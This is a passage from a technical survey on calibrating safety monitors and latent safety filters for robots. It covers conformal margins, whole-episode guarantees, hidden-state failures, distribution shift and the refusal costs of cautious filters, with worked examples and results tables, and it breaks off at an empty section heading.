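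4. In use, subtract C times its scale from each output.

With probability at least 90%, all the reduced outputs are then at or below their true values at the same time. Lowering the inputs of "and" and "or" never raises the result, so the value of every formula computed from these outputs is also at or below its true value. The bounds on the formulas all hold whenever the bounds on the outputs do, so the 90% needs no correction for the number of formulas.

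Hoxha and colleagues report narrower margins than this shared one. For each formula, they take the largest error over only the outputs that the formula uses. They can compute this from stored calibration errors without collecting more data or rerunning the network. Each margin covers its own formula with probability 90%, so an operator who monitors ten formulas this way has no 90% guarantee that all ten bounds hold together.

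### A random moment or a whole episode

A 90% guarantee can apply to a random moment in an episode or to the whole episode. For a random-time guarantee, the engineer picks one moment at random from each calibration episode and ranks the errors at those moments. For a whole-episode guarantee, the engineer ranks the largest error from each calibration episode.

Suppose a robot completes 100 episodes of 80 moments each. A 90% random-time guarantee allows about 800 of the 8,000 bounds to fail, which could mean eight failures in every episode. A 90% whole-episode guarantee allows about ten episodes to contain any failures. A safety case for a complete journey needs the whole-episode guarantee, because one false "safe" can lead to an accident.

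*When World Models Lie* limits how far its safety filter searches around a predicted latent state by taking a quantile of the errors within each trajectory, then a quantile of those results across trajectories. With allowed miss rates of 5% for the first step and 10% for the second, there is a 90% probability that at least 95% of the moments in a new trajectory stay within the bound.

Hoxha and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee on the simulated crossroad, with 1,000 calibration and 500 test episodes. Their baseline uses the same encoder with separate quantiles and a union correction. The table shows the margin and certified-safe rate under the random-time guarantee for the rule that the front margin has always been sufficient.

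| Window reaches back | Clause monitor | Present-value monitor | Corrected baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.33; 98.9% | 0.21; 98.6% | 1.36; 86.7% |
| 4 steps | 0.39; 96.7% | 0.38; 95.8% | 3.76; 55.9% |
| 16 steps | 0.56; 87.4% | 2.25; 60.0% | 6.68; 36.2% |

The rule held at almost every moment, so nearly all the moments that the monitor could not certify were safe. For the longest window, the clause monitor's margin is a quarter of the present-value monitor's and a twelfth of the baseline's.

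The present-value monitor has to cover the worst of 17 errors, while the clause monitor has to cover only one. Occasional gross errors could explain why the present-value monitor's margin jumps sharply between 4 and 16 steps. If 1% of frames were badly misread, independently of each other, about 5% of five-frame windows would contain a bad frame, and a 90% margin could leave those windows uncovered. About 16% of 17-frame windows would contain one, so the margin would have to cover the gross errors too.

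The union correction allows each of the 17 readings a 0.6% chance of failure, so the baseline's margins come from the fifth-largest of 1,000 errors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the baseline, because it also guards against underestimates, which the two monitors ignore.

Whole-episode guarantees remove most of the clause monitor's advantage. Its margin for the longest window rises from 0.56 to 5.61, and its certified-safe rate falls from 87.4% to 36.5%. The present-value monitor has a margin of 6.67 and a rate of 36.2%. Both rates are about the same as the baseline's, although the baseline guarantees much less. The union correction therefore lowers the certified-safe rate here about as much as guaranteeing the whole episode does.

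### Results on recorded traffic

The second test used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 1,066 calibration and 567 test scenarios of 8.8 seconds each. The traffic was real, but Hoxha and colleagues drew the images as small bird's-eye views of the recorded scenes. The results therefore provide little evidence about errors in interpreting images from a car's camera. The table again shows the margin and the certified-safe rate for the front predicate.

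| Window reaches back | Clause monitor, random time | Present-value monitor, random time | Clause monitor, whole episode | Present-value monitor, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.81; 98.1% | 0.91; 98.1% | 5.96; 70.7% | 4.27; 78.8% |
| 4 steps | 0.82; 96.9% | 1.64; 91.0% | 6.36; 64.1% | 4.27; 75.4% |
| 16 steps | 1.91; 85.5% | 2.94; 74.4% | 8.78; 40.7% | 4.27; 65.5% |

The clause monitor has a smaller margin than the present-value monitor at every window length under the random-time guarantee, and a larger one under the whole-episode guarantee. The present-value monitor's whole-episode margin is 4.27 in every row because the largest error in an episode doesn't depend on how the episode is divided into windows. Hoxha and colleagues write that the present-value monitor again outperforms the clause monitor on both benchmarks when the guarantee covers whole episodes, but on the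 crossroad the clause monitor still had the smaller margin and the higher certified-safe rate for every rule they report.

Combining rules lowers the rates further. A lane-change rule required the front, left and right to have been clear over the last four steps. The clause monitor certified 76.8% of moments and the present-value monitor 68.4%, with no false certifications. A conjunction of three stricter predicates was true at 34% of moments. The clause monitor's certified-safe rate for it was 2.6%, compared with 0.2% for the present-value monitor, and both fell to 0.0% under the whole-episode guarantee.

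### Guarantees for the calibration set in hand

All these probabilities are averages over possible calibration sets, and an engineer with an unlucky set gets less than 90%. A stronger statement has two probabilities: with confidence 1 − β, the calibration set is one for which the bound holds with probability at least 1 − α. The 2024 survey by Lindemann and colleagues gives a simple way to obtain it, which is to raise the quantile from 1 − α to

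1 − α + √(ln(1/β) / (2n)).

With n = 1,000, α = 10% and β = 1%, the quantile rises from 90% to 94.8%, so the engineer takes the 949th smallest error instead of the 901st. With 99 cases, the formula gives a quantile above 100%, so the bound is infinite.

The pacSTL intervals described in an earlier section have a guarantee of this two-part form. For the simulated quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues fitted an ellipsoid to 1,500 simulated states at each time step, then checked the whole sequence of ellipsoids against 1,500 new trajectories. With β set to one in a billion, this gave a probability of at least 90.9% that a further trajectory stays inside the ellipsoids. A trajectory that stays inside has a robustness value within the computed interval, so the guarantee applies to any formula without separate calibration.

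The interval estimated directly from robustness values, the counterpart of a margin on the final value, was narrower and had a better guarantee, 97.8%. But estimating it took 6.6 seconds, including 6.1 seconds to simulate trajectories, while evaluating a formula on the stored ellipsoids took 0.4 seconds. The ellipsoids were also more conservative than their guarantee suggests, since all of 150,000 additional quadrotor trajectories had robustness values inside the interval computed from them.

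Krasowski and colleagues assume that the predicates are exact functions of the state, so their intervals account for uncertain motion but not for misread images. To use the method with learned predicates, an engineer would have to widen each predicate's interval by a bound on its grounding error, and also account for the chance that the error exceeds this bound.

### What an average can hide

Random-time guarantees average over safe and unsafe moments. For example, in one row of the Waymo results, for a predicate labelled pₛ over the last four steps, the rule was true at 96% of moments. The clause monitor certified 85.0% of all moments, and 98.5% of those certificates were correct. For 40,000 moments, these percentages give the following counts.

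| | Certified safe | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 33,490 | 4,910 | 38,400 |
| Truly unsafe | 510 | 1,090 | 1,600 |
| Total | 34,000 | 6,000 | 40,000 |

The 510 false certificates are 1.5% of all certificates and 1.3% of all moments, well within the 10% allowance. They are also 31.9% of the unsafe moments. Hoxha and colleagues report the same 31.9% as the false-positive rate, which confirms that the term means the share of unsafe moments certified safe. For the same rule, the present-value monitor certified 71.9% of moments with 99.4% precision. The same calculation gives it a false-positive rate of 10.8%, which agrees with the reported 10.4%, allowing for rounding.

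The 90% guarantee provides almost no assurance for a danger this rare. A program that labeled every moment safe without using the images would be wrong at only 4% of moments, less than the 10% that the guarantee allows.

The errors must also have been larger than usual when the rule was broken. The margin was 2.11, so a false certificate requires a learned value of at least 2.11 when the true value is below zero. Errors therefore exceeded the margin at no fewer than 32% of the unsafe moments, although the calibration aimed for 10% overall. A likely reason is that networks trained mostly on safe scenes produce readings that are too close to typical values when the scene is unusual.

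Drug screening has the same problem. According to *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026), conformal classifiers met their 90% coverage target overall on three datasets while covering as little as 38.9% of the rarer class, which is usually the one chemists want. On a heavily imbalanced dataset of clinical-trial toxicity, coverage of the rare class was 4.2%. Calibrating each class separately restored it.

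For a safety monitor, the equivalent is to calibrate on unsafe cases alone. An engineer can pick one random moment from each calibration episode, keep only the unsafe ones and rank their learned robustness values. If the monitor outputs "safe" only when the learned robustness is above the value at the chosen rank, it will label an unsafe moment "safe" with probability at most α. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) sets the alert threshold for pilots this way, to limit the share of dangerous flights that get no early warning.

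The rank rule needs at least 19 unsafe cases for α = 5% and 99 for α = 1%. With 1,066 scenarios and 4% of moments unsafe, the Waymo calibration set would contain about 43 unsafe cases, which is enough for 5% but not for 1%. A smaller α also means a larger margin, and so fewer certified moments.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) explains why so few cases can be enough. A warning system that misses 5% of dangerous situations would still catch 30 out of 30 about 21% of the time, so a perfect score on 30 cases does not prove that a particular system misses fewer than 5%. The conformal guarantee is weaker because it concerns the miss rate averaged over calibration sets, and 30 cases are enough for that.

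### When a planner chooses the case

Calibration on random cases also assumes that the learned score does not affect which new case is selected. A monitor that only observes the system meets this condition, but a planner searches the plans that pass the test for the one that best meets its objective. Plans whose safety the network overestimates pass more easily, so the search tends to find them.

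*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a margin can cover random points at exactly the intended rate and still fail for every decision an optimiser returns. In the paper's example, a decision is two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1. The true rule is u + v ≤ 1, but the learned rule is v ≤ 1, so its error equals u. If calibration points are spread evenly, the 90% margin is about 0.9, which tightens the learned rule to v ≤ 0.1. An optimiser that maximises both numbers returns u = 1 and v = 0.1, which breaks the true rule. A 99% margin would fail in the same way.

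In experiments that included designing a water network and running a chemical reactor, a margin that covered about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the decisions the optimiser returned. Reweighting the calibration points to resemble the optimiser's choices does not fix this when the learned rule limits the optimum, because those choices then lie exactly on the boundary of the permitted region, where random calibration points almost never fall.

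Thind and colleagues' remedy is to calibrate the margin on the optimiser's own output. An engineer runs the optimiser with a proposed margin on a sample of tasks, checks each returned decision in a simulator, and accepts the margin only if a statistical bound on the failure rate is low enough. On new tasks, every margin they accepted this way had a failure rate below its target. For a robot, the sample would consist of complete planning problems, and the check would use the true clearance along each chosen path.

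## Errors that no margin covers

Every margin described so far works only if the error has a bound and that bound still holds when the robot is in use. There may be no bound if the encoder discards information that safety depends on. A bound that was correct for the held-out data can also be too small if conditions change after calibration.

### A hidden quantity that grows

Different physical states can share one latent state. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show how badly this can go in a system with only two variables. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so the latent state is z = x₁. The variables change at these rates:

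rate of x₁ = u,

rate of x₂ = b·x₁ − a·x₂,

where u is the robot's action. True safety is h = 1 − x₁ − ℓ·x₂, with ℓ positive. If a is negative, x₂ feeds its own growth, like the temperature of an overheating battery that a camera cannot see.

For example, let a = −1 and ℓ = 0.5, and start two runs at x₁ = 0 with no action. In run A, x₂ starts at 0 and stays there. In run B, it starts at 0.1 and grows as 0.1·eᵗ.

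| Time | z in both runs | True h in run A | True h in run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 s | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 s | 0 | 1 | −1.73 |
| 6 s | 0 | 1 | −19.2 |

The latent model "z changes at rate u" is exactly right in both runs, so the latent prediction error is zero. A monitor that receives only latent states and actions gets identical records from A and B, so it must give the same verdict on both, however long the records are.

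An engineer with access to the true h during calibration would notice the problem, because the latent score 1 − z stays at 1 while h falls. But the margin needed to cover run B is about 2.7 after 4 seconds and 1,101 after 10. Subtracting either from a score of 1 gives a negative number, so the monitor could not certify anything.

The failure occurs only if x₂ grows, has no effect on z, and causes unlimited harm. If any one of these conditions does not hold, a guarantee is possible.

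- If x₂ decays instead of growing, it stays within a band as long as x₁ does, and a finite margin covers it.
- If x₁ changes at the rate u + c·x₂, a monitor can recover x₂ by subtracting u from the rate of z and dividing by c. This works poorly when c is small. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the measured rate becomes an error of 1 in x₂.
- If the harm levels off, for example because h contains ℓ·tanh(x₂), which never exceeds ℓ, then h is always at least 1 − z − ℓ. Keeping z at or below 1 − ℓ is then safe whatever x₂ does.

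### Two margins that carry over to the real system

For less extreme cases, Mootz and colleagues prove a lower bound on true safety for a latent barrier φ, a control barrier function on the latent state. The controller must keep φ from falling faster than α·φ, according to the latent model.

The latent model can be wrong about how fast z moves. Let γ be the largest such error and L the slope bound of φ. The error can make φ fall faster than planned by at most L·γ. If φ drops to −L·γ/α, the controller's condition requires it to rise at a rate of at least L·γ, which cancels the worst error. So φ never falls below −L·γ/α if it starts above that level.

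The other margin, D, measures how much safety varies among physical states with the same latent state. For each latent state, the designer picks one reference state and makes sure that φ is no higher than the true h there. D is the most by which h can fall below its reference value at any reachable state with the same latent state. At every moment, therefore,

true h ≥ φ − D ≥ −(L·γ/α + D),

where the last D is the largest over all latent states.

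The two-variable system shows how D behaves. Suppose x₁ stays at 0.5, x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8, b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. The latent model is exact, so γ is zero and only D matters. The barrier φ = 1 − z equals 0.5 in every row of the table, and the reference state has x₂ = 0.

| Decay rate a | Upper limit of x₂ | D | Lower limit of true h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
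| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | −2.0 |

D is finite when true safety has a lower limit among the reachable states that share a latent state. Mootz and colleagues give a condition that ensures this. If the hidden variables start within V₀ of zero, differences between them shrink at a rate of at least a, and the rest of the system pushes them at a rate of at most κ, then they stay within V₀ + κ/a of zero. D is then at most 2·(V₀ + κ/a) times the slope of h in the hidden directions. This bound can be very cautious, and for the first row of the table it is 1.43, more than three times the actual value of 0.4.

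For linear systems, an engineer can run a sharper test before training a controller. The test assumes that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that no hidden component is exactly on the border between growth and decay. D is then finite if safety does not depend on any hidden component that grows. If safety does depend on one, no continuous latent score can certify safety, except in degenerate cases.

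The theorem's lower bound is negative, so it limits how unsafe the system can become but doesn't guarantee safety. To guarantee safety, the filter has to subtract both margins from the barrier before enforcing it. It then keeps φ at or above D, which keeps the true h at or above zero. Someone also has to check that the robot can stop φ from falling at this earlier boundary. For example, a cart that can always brake before the end of a 2 m track may be moving too fast to brake before a 1.5 m mark. A monitor that judges only the present moment needs to subtract only D, because the true h is at least φ − D whatever happens next.

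### Testing encoders on a cart-pole

A cart-pole is a cart that balances an upright pole while moving along a track. In the simulations by Mootz and colleagues, the cart had to stay within 2 m of the centre, so h = 1 − |position|/2. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed can still support perfect predictions of the pole's motion, which does not depend on the cart's position. Two runs began with the same tilt, but one cart started at rest in the centre and the other started 1.5 m away, moving at 0.5 m/s. Their latent records were identical, yet the carts left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds.

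The researchers then trained 60 small networks to compress the cart-pole's four state variables into a two-variable latent state. All 60 learned to predict how the latent state moves and to imitate an expert controller. Half had an extra training term that required the cart's position to be readable from the latent state.

| | Without the extra term | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the position read from the latent state | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
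| Latent-model error γ, average | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Estimated D, median | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Encoders with room left after both margins (α = 4) | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The encoders that could support a guarantee had the larger average prediction error, so an engineer who compared only prediction errors might have chosen the wrong kind. Some of the ordinary encoders gave nearly the same latent state to a cart near the centre and one about 1.5 m away. The choice of α also matters, because a larger α shrinks L·γ/α. At α = 1, only 3 of the 30 encoders trained with the extra term had any room left, while at α = 8 all 30 did. None of the ordinary encoders had room at any α tested.

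The table omits one ordinary encoder because its controller let the cart leave the track. The barrier value was still 0.26 when the cart reached the edge. The other 59 controllers kept the cart on the track, so the comparison shows which encoders could support a guarantee but gives little evidence about which robots behave more safely. Mootz and colleagues estimated both margins from samples, which is enough to diagnose a poor encoder but not to certify a good one. Their encoders also received the true physical state, whereas an encoder for camera images may never receive the missing quantity.

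### What a camera cannot see or foresee

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied this problem on a real robot arm. They distinguish estimation gaps, where observations do not show whether the situation is unsafe now, from prediction gaps, where a failure is visible once it happens but cannot be foreseen.

To create an estimation gap, one experiment had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and keep the wax below 72°C. With both an infrared and a colour camera, the safety filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With only the colour camera, it failed in 85% of trials.

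Accuracy alone understates how much more information infrared images carry about the label than colour images do. A classifier that read the latent encoding of the images labelled 87% of cases correctly for colour and 97% for infrared. Kim and colleagues also estimated that colour images remove 22% of the uncertainty about the label, compared with 80% for infrared.

To test the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Colour images were enough to recognise a spill, but did not show beforehand whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only world model gave a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake only once.

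Extra sensors can help during training even if the deployed robot does not have them. When Kim and colleagues trained a world model that takes only colour images as input to reconstruct infrared images too, its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But the colour images contained little information about the temperature, and the filter lifted the pan earlier and at more variable temperatures than the one with an infrared camera. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but could not determine how close the wax was to the limit. A margin based on its safety score would therefore be unreliable.

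For the bottle, they calibrated the cut-off on predicted failure probability, using 50 recorded spills and a target miss rate of 12%. The colour-only filter then allowed a pour only if the predicted probability was below 2%, and the filter with touch only if it was below 24%. With either filter, rice spilled in 14% of 50 new trials with a full bottle. Calibration thus controlled the misses, but the colour-only filter still could not identify which bottles were full, so it also blocked many harmless pours (the next section gives the figures).

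### Allowing for changed conditions

Even an encoder that keeps everything relevant can become less accurate in new surroundings. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that latent safety filters can also confidently misjudge unfamiliar situations as safe. Both problems break exchangeability, so the margin must allow for the change.

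The total variation distance can measure the size of a change in conditions. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to the same event. If this distance is at most ε, errors that exceed a bound 10% of the time in the old conditions may exceed it up to 10% + ε of the time in the new ones. Calibrating for a failure rate of α − ε therefore keeps the rate in the new conditions at or below α. With 99 held-out errors, α = 10% and ε = 5%, the margin becomes the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th.

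If ε is as large as α, the margin is infinite. A change of that size could cause arbitrarily large errors in 10% of cases, and the old data would contain no sign of them.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* applies this method to the robustness value of a whole formula. In a simulated drone swarm, lowering the reference speed from 6 to 5.9 changed the distribution of errors by an estimated 0.172. This shift raises the rank from 401 to 487 for 80% coverage with 500 calibration flights. Average coverage was above the 80% target with the larger margins and below it with ordinary ones. But the researchers estimated the shift from flights at the new speed, which an engineer may not have before deployment. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), practical use of these methods has been limited because such quantities are difficult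 to evaluate, especially for high-dimensional data.

Total variation suits changes that make a few errors much worse. If fog makes every error slightly worse, bounding the increase is simpler. When no error grows by more than 0.2 m, adding 0.2 m to the old margin is enough.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use a correction of this kind, but keep it small by first adapting the calibration data. Their simulated vehicle measures a condition of its surroundings, here how fast two moving obstacles drift sideways. A generative model produces prediction errors typical of that condition, and the vehicle computes its margin from them. An extra allowance covers the difference between generated and real errors.

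When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, a margin based on the original conditions led to frequent safety violations. Margins based on generated errors without the allowance also led to violations. With the allowance, safety was nearly perfect and coverage met its 90% target in all ten test environments. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where the margins no longer covered the errors. The generative model had been trained on five of the environments, and most of the others lay between those five, so the results provide little evidence about conditions outside that range.

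### When the robot causes the change

A robot's behavior can also invalidate its calibration. If a smaller margin lets a car drive closer to pedestrians, they may move differently from those in the calibration recordings. Recalibrating on new recordings gives a new margin, which changes the car's driving again.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this circle by starting with a very large margin and shrinking it gradually. After each round of driving, they set

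new margin = newly calibrated bound + β × change in the car's plan,

where β limits how strongly other people's movements respond to the car's. The change in the plan depends on the new margin, so both have to be found together. If each metre of change in the margin can alter other agents' movements by at most κ metres, with κ below 1, the smallest sufficient margin when the new bound q is below the old margin r is (q + κ·r)/(1 + κ).

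In a simulation with six drones, r was 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, so the new margin was 3.82 m, even though the latest flights seemed to justify 1.31 m. The margin fell to about 1 m by the fifth update.

Leaving out the allowance did no visible harm in that test, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions. But in a simulated encounter between a car and a pedestrian, recalibrating without the allowance cut coverage to nearly zero in the early rounds, while margins with the allowance kept it at the 90% target. The guarantee depends on β, which is hard to know for real pedestrians. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses the same rule, adding a term for the policy change to the calibrated bound before the next policy is deployed.

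### Margins that adapt during use

When nobody can bound the change in advance, the robot can adjust its margin as errors occur. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal compare each latent state that the world model predicts with the one the encoder computes from the next image. The distance between them is the latent prediction error. Their filter finds the lowest safety value V within some radius of the predicted state, rather than checking V only at that state. If the lowest value is too low, a backup controller takes over.

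The radius is the 1 − αₜ quantile of past errors, and adaptive conformal inference updates αₜ after every step:

next αₜ = αₜ + λ·(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With the paper's settings, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. The radius therefore widens after misses and narrows when predictions are good. A cap, calibrated on whole trajectories as described in the previous section, stops the search from reaching latent states that make no physical sense.

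Without the cap, the share of misses over T steps is guaranteed to be within 17/T of 20% for any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not. With the cap, the guarantee is weaker and again requires exchangeability between trajectories. In the simulated arm experiments, it guarantees with probability 95% that the share of misses is at most 30% + 17/T, which is 47% for an episode of 100 steps.

A long-run average also does not limit when the misses happen. They could all fall in the second before a collision, which is why Rahaman and colleagues argue that such guarantees do not ensure safety at each moment. The radius widens only after an error. Starting from αₜ = 0.2, it takes five misses in a row to force the radius to its cap, which is half a second at the simulated arm's normal time step. After a long calm period, αₜ is higher, so reaching the cap can take longer.

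Despite this weak guarantee, the method worked well in tests. In one, a simulated car entered a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. The prediction error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle. The car crashed when it used either of two other adaptive filters. The filter from Seo and colleagues checks for disagreement among several predictions, but all of them were wrong in the same way. The filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) compares a learned safety value with an updated estimate of it. Both came from the same faulty world model, and comparing them did not reveal the error for several steps after the car entered the zone.

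Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded throws and counted how many failures each filter prevented. Under normal conditions, all the filters prevented a significant number. When the images arrived ten steps late, about two-thirds of a second, the best alternative prevented only half as many as the new method. Searching for the lowest V roughly doubled the computing time, to 40 milliseconds per step, which was still fast enough for the arm.

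Cao and Bansal state that their filter has no formal safety guarantee. If the calibration recordings contain no recovery manoeuvres, the filter's interventions can also break the exchangeability that the capped guarantee needs. The method can respond only to errors that appear in the latent state. In the two-variable system of Mootz and colleagues, the latent prediction error stays at zero while the hidden quantity grows, so the radius would not widen.

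## What caution costs in usefulness

A robot with a radius of 0.4 m has to pass through a corridor 2.4 m wide and keep at least 0.5 m from both walls. In the middle, its edge is 0.8 m from each wall, so the best possible robustness value is 0.3 m. If the margin is 0.4 m, the monitor cannot certify any plan, even though driving down the middle is safe.

The robot's centre must stay at least 0.9 m from each wall to obey the rule, which leaves a strip 0.6 m wide. A margin of m metres narrows the strip from both sides, to 0.6 − 2m metres. With a margin of 0.1 m the strip is 0.4 m wide, but at 0.3 m it shrinks to a line, and beyond that the robot has to find another route or stay where it is.

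Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, measured this effect on random maps with five round obstacles. They calibrated a bound on how far a vehicle strays from its planned path, then shrank both the free space and the goal by that amount. As the required probability of success rose from 30% to 90%, the planner found plans for moderately fewer maps, but those plans were more reliable. For a simulated quadrotor, the share of plans that reached the goal safely rose from about 80% to 100%, compared with about 55% for a planner that did not account for this deviation.

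Those percentages leave out the maps for which the planner found no plan. The guarantee covers all maps, so the failure rate can be higher among the plans the planner finds, just as it can among safe verdicts.

### The least a filter must refuse

Caution also reduces usefulness more when an encoder gives safe and unsafe situations similar latent states. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026), Mootz and colleagues measure this loss from recorded transitions, each made up of a starting state and an action. A transition is a hazard if the action leads to a failure even when a backup manoeuvre follows, and safe otherwise.

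Two camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so the researchers group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard. In this example it is 50%, because cells B and C contain 50 of the 100 safe transitions.

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
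| C | 20 | 9 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse at least this share of the safe transitions. To prove it, let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. The filter has to refuse every cell where bⱼ is at least 1, and it then refuses all the safe transitions in those cells too. The share of safe transitions it refuses is therefore at least

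(sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells),

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

The example also shows that catching the last few hazards can mean refusing many more safe transitions. A filter that accepts cell B misses one hazard in ten but refuses only 20% of the safe transitions.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so the measure is useful only for comparing encoders at the same cell size. The margin D from the previous section doesn't work for this comparison because, with yes-or-no labels, it reaches its maximum as soon as one latent state covers both a safe case and a hazard.

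### A maze with a movable block

Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. Each run has a randomly placed block. The encoders receive two camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. An action consists of five pushes, and when the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

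The designs differ in where the safety labels enter the training.

- **Planner's encoder.** The world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier learns to recognise hazards from its latent state.
- **Jointly trained encoder.** The world model learns to predict the safety labels as well as the next latent state.
- **Separate encoder.** A second, smaller encoder learns from the safety labels alone, and the planner keeps the original world model.

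Each filter uses a trained classifier, which can distinguish transitions within a cell. The researchers calibrated all three filters to miss at most 2% of hazards, using one hazard from each of 598 recorded episodes.

| | Planner's encoder | Jointly trained encoder | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, with 100 groups of latent states | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
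| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

All three filters meet the 2% target within sampling error, yet two of them accept more than a tenth of the hazards caused by the block. Most hazards involve the walls, which never move, so the ball's position and velocity are enough to predict them. A filter that catches nearly all the wall hazards can miss many block hazards and still meet the overall target.

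To confirm that the planner's encoder loses information about the block's position, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block is, so that the same action is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's encoder produced the same result for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter on the separate encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs, compared with 10% for the filter on the jointly trained encoder.

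The next test ran the planner with each filter. Goals and stops are given as shares of the 109 runs in which the ball could reach the goal, and contacts as shares of all 150 runs.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| True state from the simulator | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's encoder | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
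| Jointly trained encoder | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The filter on the separate encoder did not reduce the number of goals reached overall, because most of the runs it stopped would otherwise have crashed. It allowed more wall contacts than the other filters, but a stopped ball can't hit anything, so comparing contacts alone favours the filter that refuses the most.

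Refusals rise steeply as the permitted miss rate falls.

| Permitted miss rate | Planner's encoder | Jointly trained encoder | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.9% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 20.5% |
| 0.5% | 55.5% | 54.3% | 24.7% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |

The choice of encoder hardly matters at 20%, but the separate encoder more than halves refusals at 0.2%. With 598 calibration hazards, the cut-off for 0.2% is the lowest score any of them received, so a single unusual hazard can set it.

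The refusal rate depends on the classifier as well as the encoder. When the same small classifier received the true state, including the block's position, it refused 25.9% of safe actions at the 2% level, more than with the separate encoder. So the refusal rates don't show the best any filter could do with each encoder.

The results come from one environment and one world model, and the researchers trained each of the first two encoders only once. They also calibrated on random actions, so the 2% guarantee does not cover the runs with the planner.

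### Better estimates and separate margins

The most direct way to reduce refusals is to reduce the error. In the corridor, a sensor accurate to 0.2 m instead of 0.4 m would leave a strip 0.2 m wide.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, measured how sensor error affects a simulated robot arm that carries objects past a charged battery. A metal object that comes close to both terminals at once could short-circuit the battery. With exact positions, one of their filters let the arm finish 44.3% of its tasks, and a hazard occurred in 1.6% of runs. A persistent error in the terminals' positions, with a standard deviation of 20 mm, lowered success to 37.5% and raised hazards to 9.4%. An error half as large in the carried object's size caused hazards in 12.0% of runs, because it makes the distances to both terminals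 wrong in the same direction.

Separate margins for each predicate also help. If the robot in the corridor can measure its distance from the left wall to within 0.1 m and from the right wall to within 0.4 m, separate margins leave a strip 0.1 m wide, while a shared margin leaves none.

Errors can also differ by time step. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) sets a separate margin for each step of a building controller's forecast. The controller carries out only the first step before it plans again, so that step's guarantee depends only on the first margin, though the later margins still influence the plan.

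When the estimates are equally accurate, extra margins may help little. Cao and colleagues tried a rule with one margin for being near both terminals and a smaller one for being near either. Across a range of settings, it did no better than rules with a single well-chosen margin. The filter had exact positions in that test, so there was no difference in accuracy that a second margin could account for.

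### What the robot does after a refusal

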